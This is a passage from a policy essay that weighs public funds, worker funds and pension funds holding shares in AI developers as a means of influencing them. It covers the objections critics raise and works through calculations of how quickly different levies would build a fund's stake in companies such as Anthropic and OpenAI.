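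These arguments work well for requests for information, because a report costs a company little and may reveal a risk that investors have overlooked. A vote for a long delay is harder to justify. Trustees would need evidence that the expected harm to their other investments was larger than the lost profit, and experts disagree widely about the chance of a serious AI accident. A member who retires next year may also care more about this year's share price than about a disaster ten years away.

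Trustees can ask their members for their views. In a PensionBee survey, 72% of the customers surveyed wanted shareholders to use their votes to influence how technology companies use AI. A survey cannot override the law, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned a smaller pension. But a survey could help trustees show that a cautious voting policy was not just their personal preference.

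Funds that invest through venture firms also worry that making demands could turn them from passive partners into controlling ones. The Business and Human Rights Centre points out that limited partners already negotiate fees and ban certain investments. They could also require a venture firm to report on a developer's safety record before they commit money to its next fund. A popular venture firm could turn to other investors instead, so this would work best if several large pension plans made the same demand.

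### Who casts the votes

Many pension funds leave voting to the asset managers that invest their money. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies, according to a 2017 estimate cited by Bostrom. A manager may vote a pension fund's shares against stricter AI oversight even when the fund's members want it.

The manager has little financial reason to investigate each proposal. If it charges 0.05% a year and a good vote adds $1 billion to its clients' savings, it earns only $500,000 more in annual fees. It may also want to manage the pension plans of the companies whose boards it would oppose. UAO Research identifies both weak incentives of this kind and founders' control of the votes as limits on universal owners.

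Bostrom compares these managers to elected representatives, since many people choose where to put their money and a few then act for them. The comparison seems generous, because voters usually know they are choosing a government, while many savers join whatever fund their employer selected and never learn how it votes its shares.

A more practical answer is for pension funds to take their votes back from asset managers. A large fund can hold shares in a separate account and tell the manager how to vote them, or vote them itself, as Norway's does. Smaller funds could share the cost of a specialist team. BlackRock also lets some individual investors choose from a list of general voting policies, but they cannot vote on each proposal or write their own policy about AI safety.

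Pension funds could adopt a shared policy of opposing directors at any developer that releases a model without completing the tests it promised. Their trustees could do this without waiting for Congress. They would first need to agree on what counts as a completed test, and then apply the policy even to a company whose shares might be among their best investments.

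## The case against ownership as a means of control

Worker funds, public funds and pension funds all depend on the idea that an AI company's owners can steer it. Free-market groups, union leaders and some socialists doubt this, for different reasons. Some objections apply to any owner whose wealth depends on AI, and others only to the state.

### Owners gain when AI companies grow

Data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier share Senator Bernie Sanders' aims and think a few rich people have too much power over AI. But in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good. But We Think This Is Better* (2026), they expect public ownership to give the government a reason to act on the companies' behalf. If Nvidia's value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's Nvidia shares would double too, so its managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private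 investor. The government might also drop regulations, suppress competition or encourage people to use AI where it works badly.

The senator's own argument gives critics of ownership as a means of control some support. He writes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the benefits to the public will grow along with the companies. Anthropic made the same connection when it announced its benefit fund, saying that the more it grows, the larger the share it can dedicate to the public good, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

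As evidence, Nathan Sanders and Schneier say that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. They blame its wealth fund's stakes. But the fund invests entirely abroad, as the World Socialist Web Site (2026) points out in an article attacking the senator's plan. The Norwegian state separately owns 67% of Equinor, an energy company, according to Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank that supports the bill. That stake is a closer parallel to the bill, which would also give a government large stakes in a few domestic companies.

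Supporters can reply, as they do about a 5% gift, that the government already profits from AI through taxes. A column in Jewish World Review uses the same fact to argue against a fund, which it says would double a bet the government has already made. The reply is much weaker for a 50% stake. If a half-owned company's profit fell by $1 billion, the government would lose about $210 million in taxes, and the fund's half of the after-tax loss would raise the total to about $605 million.

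Nathan Sanders and Schneier would use separate tools to raise money and to influence AI. They point to Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use, or a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, as ways to raise money. To influence AI, they want an AI Public Option, a set of models that public institutions would build and run under democratic control. Private developers would then have to match the public models' standards to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that public servants and university researchers built with appropriately licensed data and renewable energy.

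A token tax would not remove the incentive that Nathan Sanders and Schneier worry about. If people used twice as many tokens, the tax would raise twice as much, so the government would still gain from growth. An energy tax would charge a developer as much for a safety test as for a training run that used the same electricity. A public model could give schools and hospitals a more transparent choice, but Sanders and Schneier admit that Apertus, an existing public model, does not seriously compete with the best private ones. A public model also would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous one. They see public AI as an addition to regulation, and preventing such releases would depend mostly on regulation.

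### Whether public ownership changes how employers use AI

A 2026 dispute in the socialist magazine Jacobin raised a different problem. In *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence*, Dustin Guastella argues that the public should own AI because the collective work of humanity built it. He warns that AI shares make up about a third of the stock market, so a crash could damage the whole economy. If taxpayers then had to rescue the industry, he thinks they should own it. Ben Burgis, in *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*, would go further than Senator Sanders's 50%.

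*The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* argues that a new owner would not change what AI does to workers. People earn more when they know things that employers need and cannot get more cheaply elsewhere. On this view, investors pay for AI because it offers a cheaper source of knowledge. A translation agency that replaced its staff with a model would save the same wages whether private investors or the public owned the model's developer. The article calls for a socialist movement against AI instead of nationalization.

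Bruenig replies to people who object to AI itself that who owns it is irrelevant if they want to ban it, but that somebody has to own it if it is going to exist. This does not fully answer the objection. When a translation agency replaces its staff with AI, for example, the agency makes that decision, and the fund owns no part of the agency.

A better reply is that a large owner could change the terms on which a developer sells its models. A fund with half the votes at every major US developer could press them all to require customers to consult their workers before using AI to cut jobs. Some customers would ignore the rule, and others could switch to Chinese models that anyone can download. The fund would still have some power over employers, whereas a fund with 5% of one developer would have almost none.

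Other contributors accept collective ownership but want someone other than the state to exercise it. *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* says that elected officials should not govern AI and that the people it affects should have real power over its development and use. It also describes Cecilia Rikap's objection that an American takeover would be unfair to the rest of the world, whose data helped train the models. She wants international democratic control. *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* proposes purpose trusts, which hold property to serve a stated purpose. Different trusts could pursue different goals, so no single government would decide what AI was for. Someone would still have to appoint the trustees.

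### Political control of companies

Free-market critics are more worried that state ownership would change companies too much. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned in June 2026 that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that Sacks fears a government AI that could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Sacks said he could "almost support" Senator Sanders' plan as a punishment for AI executives who had scared the public with predictions of mass job losses.

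The American Action Forum expects the damage to reach ordinary business decisions. Suppliers might try to win contracts through their relationship with the White House instead of the quality of their products. Private directors might change their votes for fear of government retribution. The companies could use the government's place on their boards to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. A start-up bidding for a Pentagon contract, for example, might face a rival that shares its profits with the government awarding the contract.

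The American Action Forum also objects to one owner having representatives at every major developer. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law, bars the same person from serving as a director of two competing companies. Sending a different representative to each company might not solve the problem if they all had the same instructions. But the Forum overstates the law when it describes common ownership as generally illegal. Section 8 covers who runs companies rather than who invests in them, and large asset managers already own shares in many competing companies.

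Some of these predictions conflict. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* complains that the fund's directors could vote against a company's financial interests, which would reduce the profits meant to pay for the public's dividends. Nathan Sanders and Schneier expect the fund to put too much weight on profits. Bruenig calls this a classic contradiction, in which critics describe the state as a greedy capitalist when they want more regulation and as a clumsy planner when they want less. He thinks the outcome depends on the goals of the officials in charge. Equinor, for example, makes large profits, while the US Postal Service is not meant to.

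The contradiction is smaller than he suggests, because the critics are talking about different decisions. A government could resist a safety rule to protect profits and the fund's value, and also press a developer to make its chatbot more favorable to the president, since that would cost little.

Bruenig's stronger point is that a president does not need shares to pressure a company, as Trump's attack on Intel's chief executive showed. His own example is CBS, whose late-night host Stephen Colbert criticized the Trump administration. By contrast, he says the most important thing Trump has done with an existing state-owned enterprise was to stop the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, from outsourcing some IT jobs. Private ownership does not prevent conflicts of interest either. ProPublica's *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* found that 380 of Trump's political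 appointees or their spouses owned Nvidia shares or had other financial ties to the company.

Politicians can interfere with private companies too, but public ownership could still add to the danger. A chatbot that millions of people consult about politics is a far more tempting target for a president than a power company's IT department. When an official publicly threatens a private company, the company can complain or sue. If the public owns a stake, a director representing that stake can make the same demand in a private board meeting, and other shareholders may never hear about it.

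Dean Baker, an economist at the left-leaning think tank CEPR, shares the concern about Trump. He says the Supreme Court has let the president put anyone in charge of any agency except the Federal Reserve, so the independence of Senator Sanders's commission might not last. Baker proposes that every corporation give the government nonvoting shares instead of paying corporate tax. At the current tax rate, the government would own 21% of each company.

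Baker also worries that a fund would spend public money on overpriced AI shares. That criticism applies if the government buys the shares, but under the senator's tax the government would pay nothing for them.

Careful design could reduce political interference. The Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre, traces the problem to the 1930s, when Senator Arthur Vandenberg worried that investing Social Security's reserves in private companies would give Washington too much power. Congress restricted the reserves to government debt. Canada later let its national pension fund buy shares, but an independent process selects the fund's directors for their expertise, and changing the law that governs it requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces.

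The Canadian model would be an awkward way to influence AI companies. It works by keeping political goals out of investment decisions, whereas the senator's commission would exist to pursue public safety and worker welfare. Fund managers who ignored politicians and sought only good returns would be unlikely to abuse their votes, but they would also have little reason to delay a profitable AI model.

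### When the regulator is also an owner

A government that owns part of a developer has a conflict of interest, because it also writes the rules for that developer. After the Intel deal, Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, who ran a federal programme to support chipmaking under President Biden, asked whether officials would set chip policy as "national stewards or as corporate shareholders".

Canada has taken on both roles. Its government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in the Toronto AI developer Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said the investment gave Canadians "a seat at the table".

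The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* cites Alfred Kahn, an economist who led the US airline regulator in the late 1970s, in support of the objection. Kahn had written that a commission responsible for an industry tends to confuse the public interest with the interests of existing companies. He found the problem so bad at the airline regulator that he helped abolish the agency. But the agency owned no airlines, so its history shows that regulators can come to protect an industry without owning shares in it. The same risk applies to the regulation that many critics of public funds prefer.

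Bruenig replies, as Wilkins and Tucker do, that an owner can act faster than a regulator, and adds that an owner can also act more precisely. A regulator might need a general rule about testing before it could stop a release, but the fund's directors could ask for two more weeks of tests.

Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, agrees that control is the main reason to consider a public stake. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, he argues that the tax paid in shares that Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed is too weak for this purpose because it would give the public only limited rights. He prefers a golden share like the one the government holds in U.S. Steel.

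He also thinks the government would have to sell shares to raise money, which would reduce its stake. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that a fund that owned half of each company could sell shares regularly without losing influence. That seems too optimistic. If the fund sold 5% of its holding every year and received no new shares, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

Avi-Yonah's other concern is political. If an AI system caused serious harm, voters might blame the government for failing to stop a company it partly owned. He thinks this could discourage politicians from taking a stake at all. If they did take one, fear of blame could make them more careful and offset some of the financial incentive to favour growth, but it could also tempt them to hide an accident.

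Avi-Yonah suggests that even a golden share may not be enough if AI soon matches human intelligence. He points to how American governments treated railways, power companies and other essential businesses as public utilities. Regulators supervised these companies continuously and controlled their prices, usually without owning them. A similar regulator for AI might inspect developers throughout training and approve each major release. It would give the government more direct control than an ordinary shareholder has, but it could be vulnerable to the problem Kahn described.

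### Why American unions prefer bargaining

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 US unions representing 15 million workers, has not adopted public ownership as its answer to AI. Its president, Liz Shuler, told the Semafor reporter Eleanor Mueller in June 2026 that taking shares was not "necessarily" the unions' vision of how the economy could work better for working people. She said similar schemes that Trump had promoted in other industries never seemed to benefit workers.

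Shuler was answering Mueller's question about companies giving shares to the federal government under Trump, not judging worker funds or an independent commission. The AFL-CIO had taken no formal position on Trump's earlier deals. But its own plan, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists eight priorities, none of which involves owning shares. The priorities include bargaining over new technology, human review of automated decisions about pay and dismissal, and the right to override an AI system in dangerous situations. The unions also want a role in taxpayer-funded research.

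Shuler expects most progress to come from state legislatures and elections, because the federal government is doing little. She told Brady (2026), in *Can unions power the AI economy?*, that she also wants companies to "get workers in the lab" while they develop AI. Her model is the AFL-CIO's December 2023 partnership with Microsoft, which covers training and policies for responsible AI.

Collective bargaining has an advantage over shareholding because workers negotiate directly with the employer that uses the technology. A nurses' union can negotiate with a hospital over whether software sets staffing levels. A fund that owned part of the software's developer would have to influence the hospital indirectly. But the nurses cannot bargain with the developer over whether to release its next model, since they don't work there.

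Most American workers have no union, and those who do could lose bargaining power if AI took over much of their work, because a strike is less of a threat to an employer who needs fewer people. Shareholders keep their votes whether or not the company needs their labour. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that payments from a public fund would also help workers bargain, since someone with another source of income can more easily refuse a bad job. Ownership and union bargaining could work together, as Meidner's union federation assumed when it proposed a fund to support its wage bargaining.

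### Whether the fund would make AI safer

People concerned about catastrophic risks from AI have discussed the senator's plan only briefly. ScienceMon (2026) asked *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad for AI safety?* on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and received only a few replies.

One user, Michael Dickens, thought the fund could reduce the incentive to race. If being first would earn a founder $10 billion, giving half of the company to the public would cut that gain to $5 billion, while the danger to the founder's own life would stay the same. But Dickens worried that people who received money from AI might become less willing to support strict regulation.

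Trump hopes that a plan to let Americans share in AI companies' success will make them view AI more favourably, and told reporters that "they're going to like it better". Dickens guessed that people would still dislike AI, and suggested comparing the views of people with and without retirement savings, which usually include some AI shares. He recognised that the comparison would be hard to interpret, because people with savings also tend to be richer and have more secure jobs.

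Another user, Matrice Jacobine, doubted that a public owner would resist safety measures. Jacobine argued that the economy already depends heavily on AI companies, and that a pause might even improve their finances because training new models is expensive. A pause could save the companies cash in the first year, but investors value developers for their expected growth, so a long pause could still reduce the value of the fund's shares. Jacobine was more worried that a badly designed fund would concentrate power in the presidency.

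### Which objections would defeat a worker fund

The growth objection applies to a worker fund too, especially if a developer's own employees run it. The objection is weaker if people in other industries elect the trustees. A call-centre worker who received $500 a year from the fund but expected to lose a $40,000 job would have little reason to vote for faster automation. Giving these workers a vote would also help answer the socialist objection, though the fund would still have no direct power over the call centre.

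Most objections to state ownership would not apply to an employee fund if workers elected its trustees. The president could not appoint allies to run the fund, and the regulator would not own a stake in the companies it regulates. A union with a large stake might still lobby against rules that threatened that stake. A fund with shares in several rival developers would also raise the American Action Forum's concern about competition. If the government appointed the trustees, as it did for the Swedish funds that parliament enacted, the political objections would apply again.

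### The facts in dispute

The objections depend on these claims:

- Governments that own part of an industry regulate it less strictly than they otherwise would. The growth and regulator-as-owner objections both need this to be true.
- Public and worker owners seldom give up financial returns for social goals, even when their rules allow it.
- Shares let politicians interfere in ways that contracts, licences and public threats do not.
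- No appointment process can keep a fund independent of the president while still letting it pursue public goals.
- Employers, rather than developers, decide how AI affects jobs, and they can easily change suppliers if a developer imposes conditions.
- Unions can still bargain effectively when AI reduces an employer's need for workers.
- AI companies will pay such small dividends that a fund must sell shares to raise much money.
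- People who receive income from AI become less willing to support limits on it.

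## How fast a fund's stake can grow, and from which shares

A fund can influence a company only once it has shares, and the proposals differ in how quickly they would provide them. Senator Sanders's 2026 bill would transfer half of a company at once. Meidner's levy on profits, with shares priced at market value, would take centuries to transfer half of Anthropic at its current profits.

### A levy on profits

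Suppose a company has *N* shares and earns a yearly profit equal to a fraction *p* of its market value. Each year it must give a fund new shares worth a fraction *s* of that profit. At the market price, this means issuing *s* × *p* × *N* shares, so the total number grows by a factor of 1 + *sp*. If the company issues no shares to anyone else, its other owners still have their original *N* shares after *t* years, out of a total of *N*(1 + *sp*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The fund owns the rest, so its stake is:

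1 − (1 + *sp*)<sup>−*t*</sup>

Meidner's plan set *s* at 20%. If profits equal 10% of market value, the number of shares rises by 2% a year, and the fund owns 18% of the company after ten years and half after 35. If profits equal 1% of market value, reaching half takes about 347 years. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage increase in shares gives roughly the number of years to reach half. The fund gets no shares from a company that never makes a profit.

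If a company's profits and market value rise together, its growth does not make the fund's stake grow faster. The stake grows most slowly at companies that investors expect to earn far more in the future, because the market value already reflects those expected profits while the levy is based only on this year's.

The fund's stake would grow much faster if the shares were priced by the value of the company's assets, as Meidner's group chose to do, than if they were priced at market value. At a developer with a yearly profit of $10 billion, net assets of $50 billion and a market value of $500 billion, the fund would own half in about 18 years at the asset price and about 174 years at the market price, if those proportions stayed the same. But the asset price would cost the other owners much more. In the first year, a levy of $2 billion would transfer shares with a market value of about $19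 billion, nearly twice the year's profit.

At Anthropic, the result depends on what counts as profit. The company had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its net loss for the first nine months was about $104 billion. Some $94.3 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic had raised money through notes that could convert into shares, and the amount it owed on paper rose with its value. So a levy on net profit would have collected nothing, partly because Anthropic had become more valuable.

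Anthropic also reported an adjusted operating profit of $2.46 billion for the third quarter. This figure leaves out staff pay in shares and some charitable gifts, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

OpenAI has no profit to tax under any common definition. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO* (2026) reports a 2025 net loss of $4.94 billion for SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI.

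The table applies a 20% levy, priced at market value, to these results. It multiplies quarterly figures by four and assumes nothing changes afterwards. Anthropic's market value of $1.72 trillion is based on its closing price of $126 a share on December 4, 2026. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German analysis of the stock, reports that price and says analysts expect revenue of $131 billion in 2027. The 30% profit margin in that row is only an assumption.

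| Company and measure of profit | Yearly profit | New shares per year | Years until the fund owns half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, net result for 2026 so far | Loss | None | Never |
| Anthropic, second-quarter operating profit | $3.9 billion | 0.05% | About 1,500 |
| Anthropic, third-quarter adjusted profit | $9.8 billion | 0.11% | About 600 |
| Anthropic, expected 2027 revenue with a 30% margin | $39 billion | 0.46% | About 150 |
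| OpenAI, third-quarter operating result | Loss | None | Never |
| SpaceX, 2025 net result | Loss | None | Never |
| Any company worth 30 times its yearly profit | 3.3% of market value | 0.67% | About 104 |

The last row is a rough guide to large, profitable companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, since 30 times profit is not an unusual price for a large technology company. They would pay the levy every year, but the fund would still own only about 6% of each after a decade.

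If lawmakers let companies deduct past losses from later profits, as the corporate income tax does, the first transfer of shares could come even later. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Counting that loss and those from the second and third quarters of 2026, OpenAI would have to make about $42 billion in profit before it owed the fund any shares.

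### A levy on the company itself

A levy that takes a percentage of the company avoids this problem, because a company can issue shares even in a year when it loses money. The formula stays the same, with the levy rate in place of *sp*. Under Altman's 2021 proposal of 2.5% a year, a fund that kept its shares would own 22% of the company after ten years and half after about 28. At the 2% rate in Sanders's 2019 plan, reaching half would take 35 years, but the plan stops at 20%.

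Painter, in *a tax on tech-quity*, took up Altman's idea and gave the example of a company worth $2 trillion with 20 billion shares. The company would create 300 million new shares, or 1.5%, in a year and give them to the tax authority. At that rate, the public would own half the company after about 47 years. Painter likes that nobody has to work out what the shares are worth or where in the world the company earned its profits.

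One reader of Painter's essay objected that such a levy favours fast-growing companies. A 1.5% levy takes the owners' entire gain for the year if their company's value rises by 1.5%, but very little of it if the value doubles. This is a good reason to hesitate over a levy on every company in the economy, but it also suggests that the owners of frontier developers could bear a much higher rate while the boom lasts, if the fund covers only those companies.

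A fund would need a high yearly levy to build a large stake soon. To own 20% of a company within four years, it would have to receive new shares each year equal to 5.7% of those already issued. Owning half in the same time would take 19% a year, far more than any of the yearly levies described so far.

A single large transfer gives the fund its stake at once. If a company issues the fund *k* new shares for every existing share, the fund owns *k* / (1 + *k*) of the company. In Sanders's bill, *k* is 1, so the fund would own half.

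Anthropic's own benefit fund could also grow through the extra 2% of shares that the board may add for every 50% rise in the company's value. If the baseline is the listing price, the share price on December 4 was already just above the level needed for the first addition. If each later 50% rise is measured from the level of the previous addition, a stake of 21% would require eight additions, and Anthropic would have to be worth almost 26 times the baseline.

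### When the company issues shares to others

A fund's stake shrinks when a company raises money by issuing shares to other investors. If the fund owns half of a company that issues 10% more shares to others every year, its stake falls to 31% after five years.

A yearly levy has to outrun this dilution. Suppose that each year a company issues new shares equal to a fraction *a* of the total to the fund and a fraction *g* to everyone else. After *t* years the fund owns:

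*a* / (*a* + *g*) × [1 − (1 + *a* + *g*)<sup>−*t*</sup>]

The part in square brackets approaches 1 as the years pass, so the stake can never exceed *a* / (*a* + *g*). With a 2.5% levy and 10% a year issued to others, the limit is 20%. The fund can own more than half of the company only if the company issues more shares to it than to all other investors and employees together.

Developers have been issuing new shares quickly, which shrinks the stake of any fund that doesn't buy more. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. In May it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In November it sold shares worth about $107 billion through its stock-market listing and a private sale to business partners. A fund that owned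 half of Anthropic in January and bought no more shares would have owned about 39% by the end of November. At OpenAI, a single $122 billion round in March would have reduced a 50% stake to about 43%.

If Anthropic kept issuing shares to investors at its 2026 pace, the limit on the stake of a fund with a 2.5% levy would be only about 8%. If it issued 5% a year to investors other than the fund, the limit would be a third. The pace will probably slow now that the company has so much cash. *Anthropic Aktie* puts its liquid funds at $131.8 billion, and Observer reports that $70.7 billion of its contracts for computing and other purchases fall due in the year to September 2027. But those contracts total $900.9 billion, so Anthropic may need investors again unless its profits grow very quickly.

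Shares promised to employees can also reduce a fund's percentage stake. At the listing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar promises, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. A fund with 20% of the existing shares would have only about 15% if all those promises turned into shares.

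Sanders's bill deals with both kinds of dilution by giving the fund a matching share for every new share the company issues. A yearly levy could include the same rule, at the same cost to the other owners. Without it, the final size of the fund's stake would depend on how much money the company raised.

### Buying shares with cash

A fund that receives cash can buy shares from existing owners, as Sweden's funds did under a law enacted in 1983. Its stake then depends on the share price and on how many owners are willing to sell.

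Anthropic's listing shows how little of a developer may be for sale even after it goes public. On November 19, 2026, trading began in the 980 million shares sold in the listing at $83 each, for about $81 billion. It was the largest listing on record, but it covered only about 7% of Anthropic's existing shares, or 5% counting stock options. By early December, about 1.2 billion of the company's 13.7 billion shares, or 9%, were available for public trading.

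American employers pay roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so a 0.2% payroll levy would raise about $26 billion. At $126 a share, that would buy 206 million shares, or 1.5% of Anthropic. If the share price rose no faster than payrolls, the fund would own 6% of the company after four years and half of it after 33. If payrolls stayed flat and the share price rose by 20% a year, each year's money would buy a sixth fewer shares than the year before, and the fund would never own more than about 9%.

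That calculation assumes all the money goes into one company. The companies covered by Sanders's bill were together worth about $14 trillion in June 2026, so the same levy would buy less than 0.2% of their shares a year. To build a substantial stake within a decade, a payroll levy would have to be far larger or be spent on shares in only a few developers.

Timing would matter as much as the rate. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares reached $115.10 on their first day and fell to $73.85 six days later. At that low, $26 billion would have bought 352 million shares, or 2.6% of the company, 70% more than on December 4.

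The effect is even greater over a longer period. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Chong's *'IPO and beyond'*. The same $26 billion equalled 42% of the company at that valuation, 7% in February 2026 and 1.5% in December. If legislators have to pay for influence at all, they will pay much more for the same amount if they wait until a developer is obviously important.

A fund with $26 billion a year could buy Anthropic shares despite the small float. In the week to December 4, investors traded an average of 212 million shares a day, about as many as the fund would buy in a year. But the float is too small for a fund to buy 20% of the company immediately, which would take 2.7 billion shares, more than twice the float. Existing owners could also refuse to sell. Amazon and Alphabet together hold nearly 30% of Anthropic, and the seven founders cannot sell most of their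 shares for a year.

More shares will come onto the market as agreements not to sell expire. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists stages that could release up to 1.6 billion shares within 76 days of the listing, and several billion more during 2027. But 20% of Anthropic would cost about $345 billion at the December price, which the payroll levy would take about 13 years to raise. After 2027, the fund's money would probably limit its stake more than the number of shares for sale.

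A fund could also buy new shares directly from the company. Anthropic's private sale to partners such as Google and Nvidia raised $26 billion, the same amount the payroll levy would raise in a year. At the listing price, this came to about 313 million shares, or 2.3% of the company. These were Class N shares, which carry no votes, so a fund that wanted influence would have had to negotiate for a different class.

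Pension savers who own index funds, which hold all the shares in a stock-market index, will get some Anthropic shares automatically. Intropic, a firm that analyses index changes, expected demand from these funds to equal about 28% of the shares in the original, smaller offering, according to Khaleej Times' *From SpaceX to Anthropic, markets have a new playbook for mega-share debuts* (2026).

However, most indexes count only a company's float, the shares that trade freely. An index fund that owns 5% of every company's float has nearly 5% of the votes at a company whose shares all trade freely, but less than half a percent of Anthropic's shares. The S&P 500 will leave Anthropic out for at least a year because it admits only companies with positive earnings over their last four quarters, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock's $1.5T Debut Won't Immediately Move The Needle For Nasdaq*. Savers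 may therefore own a much smaller part of the newest developers than of older technology companies.

### Companies and AI units without a share price

A levy that takes shares worth a set amount of money needs a share price, and an unlisted company has no reliable one. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) reports that in October 2026 some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company gave them new financial details. A company that owed a fund $10 billion in shares would have had to hand over 0.5% of its shares at the higher valuation and 0.67% at the lower one. It would therefore have a reason to argue for the higher valuation, even if it had argued for a lower one with the tax authority when valuing its employees' shares.

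A law could use the price from the latest funding round, but that price may be out of date or apply to shares with special protections. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion after the company had cut both the size of the round and its target valuation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). A levy that takes a percentage of the company doesn't require a valuation. The government would still need one to decide how much the fund could spend, since Sanders's bill ties the yearly limit to the fund's market value.

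Google DeepMind, which builds Google's AI models, has no shares of its own, so a fund that wants a stake in it has to buy or receive shares in Alphabet. The price of those shares also reflects search, advertising and cloud computing. If Alphabet is worth $4 trillion, a year of the payroll levy would buy about 0.65% of it, and most of that money would pay for businesses other than DeepMind. Funds face the same problem with the AI units inside Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

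Alphabet and Amazon shares carry an indirect interest in Anthropic. A fund with 1% of both companies would have a claim on about 0.3% of Anthropic's value, but the managers of Alphabet and Amazon would decide how to use the Anthropic shares.

Sanders would solve the DeepMind problem by separating AI businesses from their parent companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered putting the AI business into an entity partly owned by the public, but warned that the public's stake might be impossible to trade, which would reduce its value. That would be a serious drawback for a fund that planned to sell some of its shares to pay for public services, though a fund that planned to keep and vote them forever could accept it.

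### Keeping the shares or selling them

In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, the policy blogger Cameron (2026) argues that a government can use shares in AI companies to influence them or to raise money, but cannot keep doing both. Cameron points out that the 5% yearly payout in Sanders's plan is about ten times the usual dividend on technology shares. A fund would have to sell shares to pay the rest, losing votes with each sale.

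Bearer-Friend and Polcz first ruled out trading the shares because they thought the public needed them to influence the companies. But a year later they suggested that the fund in Sanders's bill could regularly sell some of its shares.

The bill's rule on matching shares makes their later view somewhat more plausible. Suppose the fund sells 5% of its holding every year, while the company issues new shares equal to 5% of the total to investors and gives the fund the same number. The fund's stake would fall from 50% to about 37% after ten years, compared with 30% without the matching shares, and would eventually settle at a third. Either way, the stake would drop below 50% in the first year.

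A fund can avoid Cameron's dilemma at many mature companies, because they regularly buy back their own shares. If a company with 100 shares buys back four, including two from a fund that owns 50, the fund receives cash and still owns half of the remaining 96. This could work at a company like Alphabet in a year when it bought back more shares than it issued, but not at a developer that is selling new shares to pay for data centres. Cameron's argument is therefore strongest for OpenAI and Anthropic.

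A fund with locked shares cannot sell them, so it can pay citizens only from dividends or loans. Suppose a fund receives no dividends and borrows 5% of its starting value each year, at 5% interest, to pay citizens. If it adds the interest to the debt, it will owe 63% of its starting value after ten years. If the share price has not risen by then, a 40% fall would leave the fund owing more than its shares are worth. Anthropic's shares fell by 36% between their first-day high and their low six days later.

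Lenders might not agree to such loans. A bank normally lends against shares because it can sell them if the borrower fails to pay, and a law that barred their sale would prevent this. The government could guarantee the debt, but taxpayers would then bear the risk. If lawmakers allowed the bank to take the shares, the fund could lose its votes during a crash.

A fall in share price does not by itself change a fund's percentage of the company. It would help a fund that was still buying shares or receiving shares worth a fixed amount each year. Cameron expects developers to lose value as soon as the government takes half their shares to slow them down. Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion would then be too high, but the fund would still own half the shares. A fund that promises no yearly payment can ignore most of these problems, which is a practical argument for separating influence from income.

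### How the timing compares with AI development

The table compares the stakes that different methods would produce after four and ten years. If the transfers began in 2027, the four-year mark would fall around the end of the decade. The actual stakes could be smaller, because the table leaves out any sales by the fund and any shares the company issues to others.

| Method | After 4 years | After 10 years |
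|---|---|---|
| Sanders's one-time tax | 50% | 50% |
| Levy of 2.5% of the company a year | 9% | 22% |
| Levy of 2% of the company a year | 8% | 18% |
| 0.2% payroll levy, spent only on Anthropic at $126 a share | 6% | 15% |
| OpenAI's reported gift | 5% | 5% |
| 20% profit levy, at a company worth 30 times its profit | 3% | 6% |
| 20% profit levy, at a company with no profit | 0% | 0% |

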